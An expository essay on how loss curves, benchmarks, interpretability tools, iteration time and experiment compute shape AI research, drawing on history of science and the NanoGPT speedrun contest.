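# How Observation Tools and the Speed of Experiments Shape AI Research

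## How an AI experiment is run, measured and timed

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly experimental. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they make the change, train the model and measure the results. Their work therefore depends heavily on what they can measure and how long they have to wait for each measurement.

### Training and loss

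A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values for these weights. For a language model, the training program feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats the process with more text. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens.

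Loss is the size of the error. Language models use cross-entropy loss, the average over N tokens of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right one:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The loss is zero if a network always gives the right token a probability of one, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if it always divides the probability equally among ten tokens that include the right one. Some researchers prefer to report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, or 10 in the second case. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two measures as equivalent and describes this kind of training as building a compressor, or equally a predictor, of a very large body of data. Researchers usually measure loss on held-out text, which the network has never trained on, because a network can lower its loss on familiar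 text by memorising it.

The training described so far is pretraining. Commercial models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that much of a finished model's skill at code and science problems comes from reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage.

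### From idea to decision

An experiment goes through six steps: idea, code, queue, run, measurement and decision. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built a small and unusually clear example, autoresearch, in March 2026. In it, an AI agent carries out the whole cycle to improve the training of a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent reads the training script and forms a hypothesis, such as that a different learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) or a deeper network would work better. It edits the script, which then trains a model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI training. The measurement is the loss on held-out text. If the loss has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old script and tries something else. The agent ran 126 experiments in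 one night.

In a longer session, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found only 20 changes that helped, or one in 35 (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. Checking that improvements carry over to larger models matters in any laboratory, because researchers test most ideas on small models first. To estimate what will happen when they scale up, they rely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to a model's size, data and computing power.

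In a company, the cycle has the same steps but involves more people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Once the code is written, the researcher submits a job to a scheduler, a program that shares out the chips, and the job usually waits in a queue before it runs. The measurement is often a separate job that has to wait as well.

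Many AI jobs fail before they produce a result. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of jobs in 2023 on two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 4,704 GPUs in total. About 40% of the jobs failed, mostly on errors near the start, and the median job lasted two minutes. On one of the clusters, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of the chip time, while pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0%. These figures are three years old and come from one laboratory, but *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports the same pattern on an 800-GPU Japanese cluster dedicated to a single language-model project, where small jobs were the most numerous but a few large ones took most of the time.

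### What the instruments read

Here, "instrument" means anything that turns a model's behaviour or internal state into a reading. The one that takes the least extra computation is the loss curve, a plot of loss against training progress, because the training program computes the loss anyway. The curve moves continuously, so a researcher can spot a failing run long before the end. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss can also track progress over years. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out code, and from those readings Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

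Loss is an average, however, so a gain on one kind of text can hide a decline on another. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that loss covers only pretraining, and that it shifts with the training data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which makes models from different families hard to compare. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

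Researchers measure that kind of progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The textbook chapter *Benchmarking AI* describes them as shared baselines that help engineers tell a real advance from an accident of implementation. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model's fix must pass the project's own tests. A benchmark score measures only success on the tasks included, and it doesn't explain why a model failed. Once every good model scores near 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic reports that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to that level in two years.

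An ablation tests how much one component of a design contributes, which a loss or benchmark score alone doesn't show. The researcher removes or changes the component, trains or runs the model again, and compares the results. The difference is the component's contribution when all the others are present. If two components do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, so both look useless. Testing every combination would solve this, but the number of runs doubles with each optional component. For a design with ten optional components, removing them one at a time takes 11 runs, including one of the full design, while trying every combination takes 1,024.

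Interpretability tools read a network's internal activity or its weights. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the internal activity to detect some property, such as whether the current sentence is a question. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test for use, a researcher can overwrite part of the activity and check whether the output changes, though this tests only the part overwritten. Sparse autoencoders offer a broader view. They are small networks that rewrite the activity as a few active features, which researchers hope are meaningful. Viewing tools then display the passages of text on which each feature is most active, and researchers interpret those passages to judge what the feature stands for.

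### Iteration time and throughput

Iteration time is the time from having an idea to reading the result of its test. Throughput is the number of experiments finished per unit of time, however long each one takes. People confuse the two by calling both "speed", but a lab that runs many long experiments in parallel can have high throughput and a long iteration time.

In a month of 160 working hours, counting only run time, a researcher doing one-hour runs can complete up to 160 successive rounds, each designed using the results of the last. A researcher whose runs take a working week can complete about four. With a hundred times as many chips, the second researcher could do a hundred runs side by side each week and get 400 results in the month, more than the first researcher gets. But they would still have only four chances to learn from the results and change course, because all the runs in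 a batch are designed with the same knowledge.

More generally, if T is the time available, τ the iteration time and k the number of experiments in each batch, a researcher can run about T/τ rounds and get k × T/τ results. Buying more chips can raise k but doesn't increase the number of rounds. A researcher who already knows which hundred settings to compare loses nothing by running them together, but one who has no idea why a model misbehaves needs multiple rounds to find out.

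At one extreme, Autoresearch runs a single agent along a single path, so each experiment can build on the one before. Karpathy would like many agents to work in parallel. Kahn quotes him as writing that the aim is to emulate "a research community" rather than one PhD student.

The run is only one part of the cycle time τ, which also includes writing the code, waiting in the queue and interpreting the result. Suppose thinking and coding take three hours, the queue two, the run one and interpretation two. A chip twice as fast would shorten this eight-hour cycle by half an hour, while removing the queue would shorten it by two hours.

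Run length varies widely. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs, according to the figures Konishi and colleagues used as their baseline. Adding chips shortens a run, but each additional chip helps less, because the chips must exchange results at every training step and wait for one another.

Requesting more chips may also mean a longer wait. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, monitored a university cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in the fall of 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, so a researcher who asked for more chips to finish sooner could easily have finished later. Jobs waited this long even though average use of the chips' computing capacity was 29%. Part of the problem was that the scheduler relied on users' estimates of how long their jobs would take, and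 those estimates were poor. Chemists and chemical engineers used most of the chip time on this cluster, so waits may well be quite different at an AI company with its own data center. At the Shanghai laboratory, evaluation jobs waited longest despite being short, because the laboratory had reserved most of its chips for pretraining.

Engineers can sometimes shorten the measurement itself. Engineers at Meta (2024) wanted to check whether a new version of Cinder, the company's variant of Python, made training jobs start faster. Trials on colleagues' real work would have taken days or weeks, but a dedicated test system gave the answer in under an hour. The engineers used these faster tests to try further changes and doubled their initial improvement. Among other things, they found that up to 10% of the execution time was spent formatting text for display.

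Slow experiments can also affect the researcher's own attention. Nicholas Carlini, who works on the security of machine learning, finds that his productivity starts to drop when a script takes more than about a second to give useful output. In *Rapid Iteration in Machine Learning Research*, Carlini (2022) describes a script of about a hundred lines that he wrote to keep slow-loading data in memory between attempts; one of his datasets took a minute to load. This is one researcher's account of his own habits, and experiments that involve training a large model cannot meet a one-second threshold.

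Coding time has fallen most in recent years. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and Anthropic says that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing power. It is less clear how much this shortens the whole cycle. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the value of extra code depends on how much code matters in a researcher's work compared with thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues.

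Throughput depends on the number of chips, the size of each run and the share of runs that fail, but a laboratory can also raise it by running unnecessary experiments. *How to maximise our AI experiment throughput?*, a blog post by the leader of a research group, proposes counting useful results per month, with insight as the aim. This is a better measure, but it is much harder to take because a failed idea can also be informative.

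### Experiment compute

Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to try ideas, rather than to train the final model or serve users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list what companies pay for before a final run begins: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and models that are never released. At the three companies they examined, these uses cost several times as much as the final runs. Spending only roughly indicates how much computing was done, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

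Computing budgets are often measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. BLOOM's training took 1.08 million GPU-hours, enough for more than a thousand experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours each. The same budget can produce results on different schedules. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips and each experiment needs 100 GPU-hours. It can run one experiment at a time on all the chips and get a result every hour, or run 100 experiments at once on one chip each and get every result at hour 100. Both schedules produce 100 results in 100 hours, but the first lets researchers revise their plans after each result, while the second lets them do so only once, at the end. Real laboratories work somewhere between the two, because splitting a small experiment across 100 chips wastes much of the chips' time on communication.

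### What leads progress?

If AI research runs on this cycle, what researchers can observe, and how soon, may determine what they discover. Views differ on what matters most. One view is that new instruments come first, because they reveal facts that nobody would have thought to look for. Another is that progress depends mainly on fast trial and error. Anthropic holds that "large-scale research progress is mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast. A third view is that the available tools determine which ideas get tried at all, so good ideas can lose for lack of suitable chips or software. An objection to all three is that understanding should come first, because researchers who cannot explain why a model works cannot tell which measurements to take or what a quick success is worth.

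## The view that new instruments lead progress

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Imagined Worlds* (1997) that new tools start scientific revolutions more often than new concepts do. He was arguing against Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had led many readers to see scientific change as a change of ideas. In Kuhn's account, scientists in a mature science share a paradigm, a picture of what the world contains, which problems matter and what counts as solving them. They work within it until too many results fail to fit, and eventually a new paradigm replaces it.

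Dyson agreed that new concepts can drive scientific revolutions but thought this was rare. Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* reproduces a talk in which Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in five hundred years (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud, plus quantum mechanics) and about twenty tool-driven ones. He said that a new concept explains old things in new ways, while the effect of a new tool is "to discover new things that have to be explained". His two examples of tools were the telescope and X-ray diffraction. The latter works out how atoms are arranged from the way they scatter X-rays, and it led to the discovery of the structure of DNA.

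Dyson didn't list the other eighteen or so, so his count can't be checked. The telescope is also a debatable example, since Galileo's observations mattered so much partly because they supported a theory Copernicus had already supplied. Dyson was also unfair to say that Kuhn relied on the single case of quantum mechanics, because Kuhn's book spends much more time on Copernicus and on Lavoisier's chemistry. Dyson put the point less strongly in *History of science. Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* (2012). According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, his thesis there was that tools drive revolutions as much as ideas do, or more. The quotation site Quotewise quotes him as saying of Kuhn's and the historian Peter Galison's views, "Both pictures are true and neither is complete."

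### Instruments with a history of their own

Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) is a history of the detectors used in particle physics. Some laboratories built devices that photographed the tracks of particles, and a single good picture could persuade physicists that a new particle existed. Others built electronic counters, which recorded enough events for a statistical argument. Galison found that each group kept its skills and standards of evidence through large changes in theory, and that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders had turning points at different times. Dyson's view depends on something like this, because instruments could hardly lead if they changed only when theories did.

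Galison also found that machinery was part of the background to Einstein's relativity, which Dyson lists as a concept-driven revolution. According to Monoversum (2015), a personal blog drawing on a history of science by Jon Agar, Einstein's job at the patent office put him in an ideal position to review inventions, including ones for synchronising electric clocks. Relativity depends on what it means for two distant clocks to agree. This doesn't make relativity a tool-driven revolution, but it suggests that classifying each revolution as concept-driven or tool-driven and counting the totals is an unreliable method.

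The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that observation is a skill. People learn to use a microscope by working on the specimen as well as looking at it. They stain it, move it or inject it with something and see what changes, until they can tell a real structure from a speck of dust or a flaw in the lens. Hacking also held that experiments often come before any theory of what they will find. William Herschel, for example, was trying out coloured filters for viewing the sun when he noticed that they let through different amounts of heat, which led him to infrared radiation. If Hacking is right, a new instrument may be of little use until enough people have practised with it.

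### Krauss's counts

Alexander Krauss, of the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics, has tried to settle the question with data. For *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), he assembled 761 major discoveries, including all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022 and 228 more from seven textbooks that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. He used the main publication behind each discovery to record how the researchers had worked. Of the discoveries, 94% involved observation, 81% involved hypothesis testing, 75% involved an experiment, and 71% involved all three. The use of a sophisticated method or instrument was the only feature common to every discovery.

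This result is weaker than it sounds, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods. Statistical methods alone contributed to 62% of the discoveries. Roger Penrose's proof about black holes and the Nash equilibrium in game theory involved no observation or experiment, but they qualify because Penrose and Nash used mathematics. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that wouldn't qualify under this definition, so the finding is consistent with Kuhn's views.

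Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, addresses Dyson's question more directly. He classes 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28%, as new methods or tools in themselves. According to AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, a second-hand report of his work, the discoverers had invented the tool they used in another 25% and had adopted someone else's in the remaining 47%. Krauss also identified ten tools, including the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and PCR (a method of copying DNA), that had each led to several later Nobel discoveries. Most were cheap to invent. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator for about $25 in 1929, or $467 in 2025 prices.

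The inventors of these ten tools had usually run into the limits of an older one. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge, which separates particles by spinning them very fast, because he couldn't learn enough about them with the ultramicroscope. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, to get around the ultracentrifuge's limits. Krauss concludes that shortcomings in tools can matter as much as gaps in knowledge.

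### From a new sight to a cheap test

The case for instruments is stronger with an explanation of how they produce discoveries. The microscope provides one, in three steps.

First, new instruments reveal objects that nobody was looking for. Science News recounts that Robert Hooke examined a slice of cork under a microscope in 1665 and named the compartments he saw "cells" because they reminded him of a monastery. Caltech notes that people knew nothing of bacteria until Antonie van Leeuwenhoek made microscopes strong enough to show them. Krauss thinks that much of what people call luck in science works this way. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), he found that discoverers reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries, and he traces such finds to the first use of a powerful new tool. For example, X-rays turned up in a discharge tube, and the first planet outside the solar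 system turned up in the readings of a new spectrograph.

Next, scientists use the new objects as units for describing everything else. In 1839 Theodor Schwann proposed that the cell is the basic unit of all living things. Biologists could then describe a leaf and a muscle in the same terms and compare them.

Finally, the units let people state hypotheses that they could not have stated before, and test them easily. With the idea of a cell, Schwann could also claim that new cells form much as crystals do, and biologists could find out that he was wrong by watching cells divide.

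New instruments can take a long time to lead to discoveries. Schwann's proposal came 174 years after Hooke examined cork, and biologists needed better lenses first. Shorter delays still occur. Physicists and chemists developed the basics of super-resolution microscopy, which shows details too fine for an ordinary light microscope, in the early 2000s. According to Nautilus, it has only recently become accessible enough for biologists to use routinely, and it has already revealed new structures inside cells.

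### A microscope for neural networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to AI. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had spent years studying individual neurons in image-recognition networks. A neuron is one of a network's small computing units, and it responds more or less strongly depending on the input. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades people had assumed networks were black boxes that nobody could understand. Olah and his colleagues suggested that deep learning might be where biology was when the microscope arrived, though on a more modest scale.

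Their main instrument was feature visualisation, in which a program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes it so that one chosen neuron responds more strongly. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it excited the neuron. They applied this to InceptionV1, a network that Google had trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories.

Some of what they found was predictable, such as neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Nobody had expected "high-low frequency detectors", neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smoothness on the other. They make sense in hindsight, since an object in focus often stands out against a blurred background. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah mentions "multimodal" neurons, which respond to the same subject in different forms and which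 researchers had previously seen only in humans.

Olah and colleagues then proposed units of description, as Schwann had. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a particular combination of its neurons, though often just one neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their third claim was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found curve detectors in four networks with different designs, but called this evidence anecdotal. They presented all three claims as speculative and noted that one of Schwann's three claims had turned out "horribly wrong".

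The units did make tests easy to run. When the researchers looked at the weights from simple curve detectors to more advanced ones, they found that the positive weights were laid out in a curve. This suggested that the later neuron responds when the earlier ones detect short pieces of curve in the right places. To check this explanation, they set the weights by hand to match it, without any training, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They also showed the neurons artificial curves, and rotated real images to see whether the response passed from one detector to the next, as it should.

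Other neurons were much harder to interpret. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, there are 25 possible connections between those meanings to untangle. Olah and colleagues called such neurons a major challenge and hoped to "unfold" them into separate features. Researchers later built sparse autoencoders to try this, much as Tiselius had responded to the failings of the ultracentrifuge.

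The argument also applies to simpler instruments. Scaling laws came from measuring loss. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues compared many language models and found smooth curves that no theory had predicted. Laboratories could use the curves to describe models in a new way and to make testable forecasts with little compute.

### Why networks are easier to study than brains

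Olah also argues that AI researchers have much better access to their subject than most scientists do. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he compares his work with that of neuroscientists, who get noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons at a time, in an animal that will eventually die. He can record every neuron in a network while it processes millions of images. If he forgets to measure something, he can run the same images through the same unchanged neurons again.

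A researcher studying a neural network also has its complete wiring diagram. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons in a brain connect to which, and a map alone would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. A neural network's weights contain all of this. The researcher can switch off a neuron, force it on or edit a single connection, and see how the output changes. Other researchers can study the identical network, so findings accumulate. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know which neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars.

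Image networks of this type also have fewer distinct neurons to study than the brain does, because they apply the same neuron at every position in the picture. This can cut the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah counts about 1,000 in InceptionV1's early vision, few enough for a small team to look at all of them, compared with about 150 million in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

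These advantages also shorten iteration time. Small recordings are "essentially instant", so a researcher can test and revise a guess many times in an afternoon. A neuroscientist might have to prepare an animal before testing the same guess.

The advantage in numbers has not lasted. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons of the comparable kind, too many for anyone to inspect by hand. Researchers outside a company can examine only the models whose weights it shares. Brains may also be easier to interpret in some ways. According to the discussion at *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a brain uses more energy when it spreads a computation widely, which favors keeping related work in one place. Artificial networks are under less pressure to keep related work together.

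### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that instruments are built from theory. Charles Townes's maser, the forerunner of the laser and one of Krauss's ten tools, relies on an effect that Einstein predicted in 1917. X-ray diffraction, another of the ten, began with a theorist, Max von Laue, who reasoned that a crystal should scatter X-rays in a regular pattern, and two colleagues did the experiment. Krauss replies that the best tools generally come from practical problems with earlier ones, and that applied researchers, rather than theorists, usually spot those problems. The history of Ernst Ruska's electron microscope supports him. Ruska recalled that he hadn't heard of the theory of electron waves when he started, and was disappointed to learn of it because it meant that his instrument would have a limit too. Both sides seem partly right, since a practical problem explains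 why somebody wanted the tool, and theory explains why Townes and von Laue expected theirs to work.

A related worry is that the theory built into an instrument shapes what people see with it. This worry applies to feature visualisation. Without constraints, the method tends to produce images full of fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to viewers, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers repeatedly adjusted the method until people found the results intelligible. If so, the images partly reflect the researchers' expectations.

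Hacking defended microscopes by pointing out that biologists can see the same small bodies in blood platelets with an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work on different physical principles. It would be a strange coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same illusion. Olah and his colleagues defended their curve detectors similarly, with seven lines of evidence, several of which don't involve feature visualisation. This is a good defence of the curve detectors, but it covers only neurons that have been tested in the same way, and Olah and his colleagues admit that some of the tests take a lot of effort for more abstract features.

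Selection is a more serious problem for the historical argument, because Krauss's sample contains only successes. It can show how many major discoveries depended on a new tool, but a laboratory deciding whether to build one needs to know how many new tools lead to major discoveries. Suppose 500 discoveries each depended on a different new tool. If scientists had built 1,000 tools in all, half of them led to a discovery; if they had built 100,000, only one in 200 did. Krauss's data fit either case. Some instruments have also led scientists to report things that don't exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing its effects. A visitor then secretly removed part of the apparatus, and the observers present still reported seeing the effects.

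The same problem affects Krauss's case against Kuhn. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* reports that scientists have abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries, and none of the major methods. But prize committees and modern textbooks mostly pick ideas that lasted, so a list based on their choices will contain few ideas that scientists later gave up.

A much larger study partly answers the objection. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a text classifier to sort more than 3 million papers from 1980 to 2019, including obscure ones. The share that mainly contributed a new method rose from about 20% to 40%, with a sharp acceleration around 1990 as computers spread. Methods papers made up between 30% and 50% of papers at every level of citation, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%, so new methods are not limited to famous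 papers. But many methods papers also attract hardly any attention, as a sceptic would expect. And a growing share of methods papers doesn't show that the methods caused the discoveries that followed.

Krauss's argument from timing is a better reply. He argues that unexpected breakthroughs tend to follow soon after the tool that made them possible, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. AcademicJobs reports from his work that the gap between tool and discovery averaged 30 years in the 1800s, while 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. Such short gaps are hard to explain if the tool was incidental. But the figures cover only tools that led to discoveries, so a laboratory can't use them to estimate the chance that a new tool will lead to one.

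The most important objection for AI is that having all the data is different from understanding it. An essay quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Science is about both ideas and data gathering* (2014) accepts that instruments determine what scientists know, but rejects collecting data just because the instruments exist. When neuroscientists applied standard methods of brain research to a simple microprocessor, they learned little about it, even though they could observe every transistor.

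In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, the version a machine runs after the names and comments have been removed. Anyone can read every byte of such a file without learning what the program does. Software engineers can still reverse engineer it by working out which memory locations hold which quantities, and Olah thinks features can play the part of those quantities in a network. The comparison is imperfect because programmers choose meaningful variables, while training follows no such plan, so a network may not divide neatly into parts that people can name.

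Olah and colleagues answer that researchers can find out by testing small claims. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and a wrong prediction refutes the explanation. They accept that such claims cover far less than a whole model's behaviour, but they think that with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about that behaviour into statements about the model's circuits.

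## The view that fast trial and error leads progress, and the objection that understanding comes first

Testing small claims one at a time takes many experiments, and some researchers think the speed of those experiments matters more than anything else. In 2017, Jeff Dean led Google Brain, one of Google's main AI research teams. In a talk that year, *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, he sorted experiments by how long researchers wait for the result. If the wait is minutes or hours, researchers can work interactively. One to four days is "tolerable", but they have to run many experiments in parallel to make up for the lost interaction. At one to four weeks, they run only the most valuable experiments and "progress stalls". For anything over a month, Dean's advice was "don't even try".

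The scale describes people's behavior as well as their output. Someone who can run only ten experiments a year will probably avoid strange ideas, because each failure uses up a tenth of the year's work.

Speed can also change which questions are worth asking. In *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, Dean gives an example from chemistry. A simulator took about an hour to calculate 13 properties of a molecule. Researchers trained a neural network on the simulator's results, and it gave equally accurate answers 300,000 times faster. One machine would need 11,000 years to process a hundred million molecules with the simulator, but only two weeks with the network. Chemists could therefore screen huge numbers of candidates and study the best ones closely.

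Dean based his scale on experience and gave no data for it. He presented it in a talk about TensorFlow, Google's software for building and training such models. The scale also applies only to experiments whose outcome is uncertain. Companies do train their final models for months, but by then they have tested the recipe on smaller ones.

### Shared data, shared code and open challenges

The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, is more interested in how fast researchers can build on each other's work. He credits the rapid progress of machine learning to three conditions:

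- **Shared data.** Anyone can download the data behind a result.
- **Shared code.** Anyone can rerun the whole experiment exactly, usually with a few commands.
- **Open challenges.** Competitors work on the same task, with an agreed measure of success and a public leaderboard.

Donoho argues that all three are necessary. In much clinical research, patient records are private, so research groups have no common dataset. In the Netflix challenge, which offered $1 million for better film recommendations, competitors generally didn't share their code, so they couldn't build on each other's programs. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge have no agreed task, and therefore no common score to improve.

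When all three of Donoho's conditions are met, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. The researcher can then change something and post a better score, which other teams try to beat. Published papers used to leave out steps, so reproducing a result was slow and often failed, and experienced researchers distrusted results from elsewhere. Donoho's conditions shorten the time between one team's result and another team's improvement on it, whereas Dean's scale covers the wait for one's own results.

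Donoho goes further and says that deep learning was not essential. In 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, won an image recognition contest, and investment in similar networks rose sharply. He thinks other methods would have improved about as much with the same investment, since challenges had already driven progress on fingerprints, faces and speech for decades. This can't be tested. By his own estimate, the world's computing capacity also grew about 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the progress came from sharing.

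Leading AI companies now keep most of their code and data private, and their models are still improving quickly. Donoho could still be right, because staff within a company can share data, code and benchmarks with each other. But this progress suggests that a large enough group can get the benefit of sharing without being open to everyone else.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a related argument for its view that progress depends mostly on tools and resources. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic sells models that carry out this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument also doesn't establish how much the rare ideas matter. If the Transformer made most of the later improvements possible, it may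 matter more than the share of research time spent on it suggests.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that meets all three of Donoho's conditions. Contestants train a small language model, originally with 124 million weights, until its loss on held-out web text is 3.28 or lower (a perplexity of about 27). Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the fastest time wins. The target comes from Karpathy's training code, which took 45 minutes to reach it in May 2024.

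Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) has three rules. Contestants can't change the stream of training or test text. They must provide enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target. And they can't use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of preparation, a rule that keeps experiments short for everyone. Contestants can change almost anything else, including the design of the network.

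By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reported a new record of 81.2 seconds, 33 times faster than the original. Much of the early gain came from the model learning more from each token. When the record reached three minutes in early 2025, the model trained on 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's code.

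Three of the changes show how varied the improvements were.

In October 2024 Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new optimizer, which is the rule for changing the weights after each batch of text. Optimizers start from the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. For a grid of weights, the gradient G equals U S Vᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and S gives the strength of each. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the network also learns from the weak directions.

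Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead applies the following formula to every strength s, five times over:

f(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The results never settle at exactly one, but Jordan found that this hardly matters. Muon needed about a third less data than Adam, the usual optimizer, and added less than 2% to the running time. Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu, later used Muon to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

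In November 2024 Braden Koszarsky cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes by changing how the model computes attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. He used FlexAttention, a newly released tool that can skip pairs of tokens the model doesn't need to compare. METR classes this as a shallow idea because the hard work went into building the tool, and Koszarsky mainly adopted it. The change was still one of the largest improvements in the contest.

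**A gate on attention.** The record of May 2026 came from three students taking a class at Yale. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made things worse. The one that worked started from a published observation that the attention output for a token, y, partly repeats information about that token which the network already carries forward by another route. If v̂ is the direction of that information, the network can remove it:

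y ← y − (y · v̂) v̂

Removing all of it in three layers left the average loss slightly too high, at 3.28155. The students then added a gate that multiplied the subtracted part by tanh(α), a number between −1 and 1 that the network learns separately for each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations). In one typical run, the learned values ranged from 0.08 to 0.96, so different heads needed very different corrections. Gates in six layers lowered the loss enough for the students to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. Dropping those steps without the gates gave a loss of 3.28316, which was too high.

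### Checking a record

Loss varies slightly from run to run because training involves some randomness, so a contestant could get below 3.28 once by luck. The rules therefore require a probability under 0.01 that luck explains the result. The students' ten runs had an average loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error of the average is 0.00105/√10, or 0.00033, so the average is about four standard errors below the target. The probability of this happening by chance is about 0.0014, so the record passes.

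*modded nanoGPT WR* presents that figure as a comparison with the previous record's loss, but it fits a comparison with the target loss of 3.28. The students' loss was only 1.3 standard errors better than the previous record's, which could easily be luck. This doesn't affect the record, because contestants compete on time and only have to meet the loss target.

Jordan initially waived the test for contestants who changed only the engineering and not the learning method, since their loss should stay the same. Later testing showed that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of about 3.281. In a later version of *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan attributes this loss to a change he had made while re-timing an earlier record. He let the four records stand.

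### How much did speed contribute?

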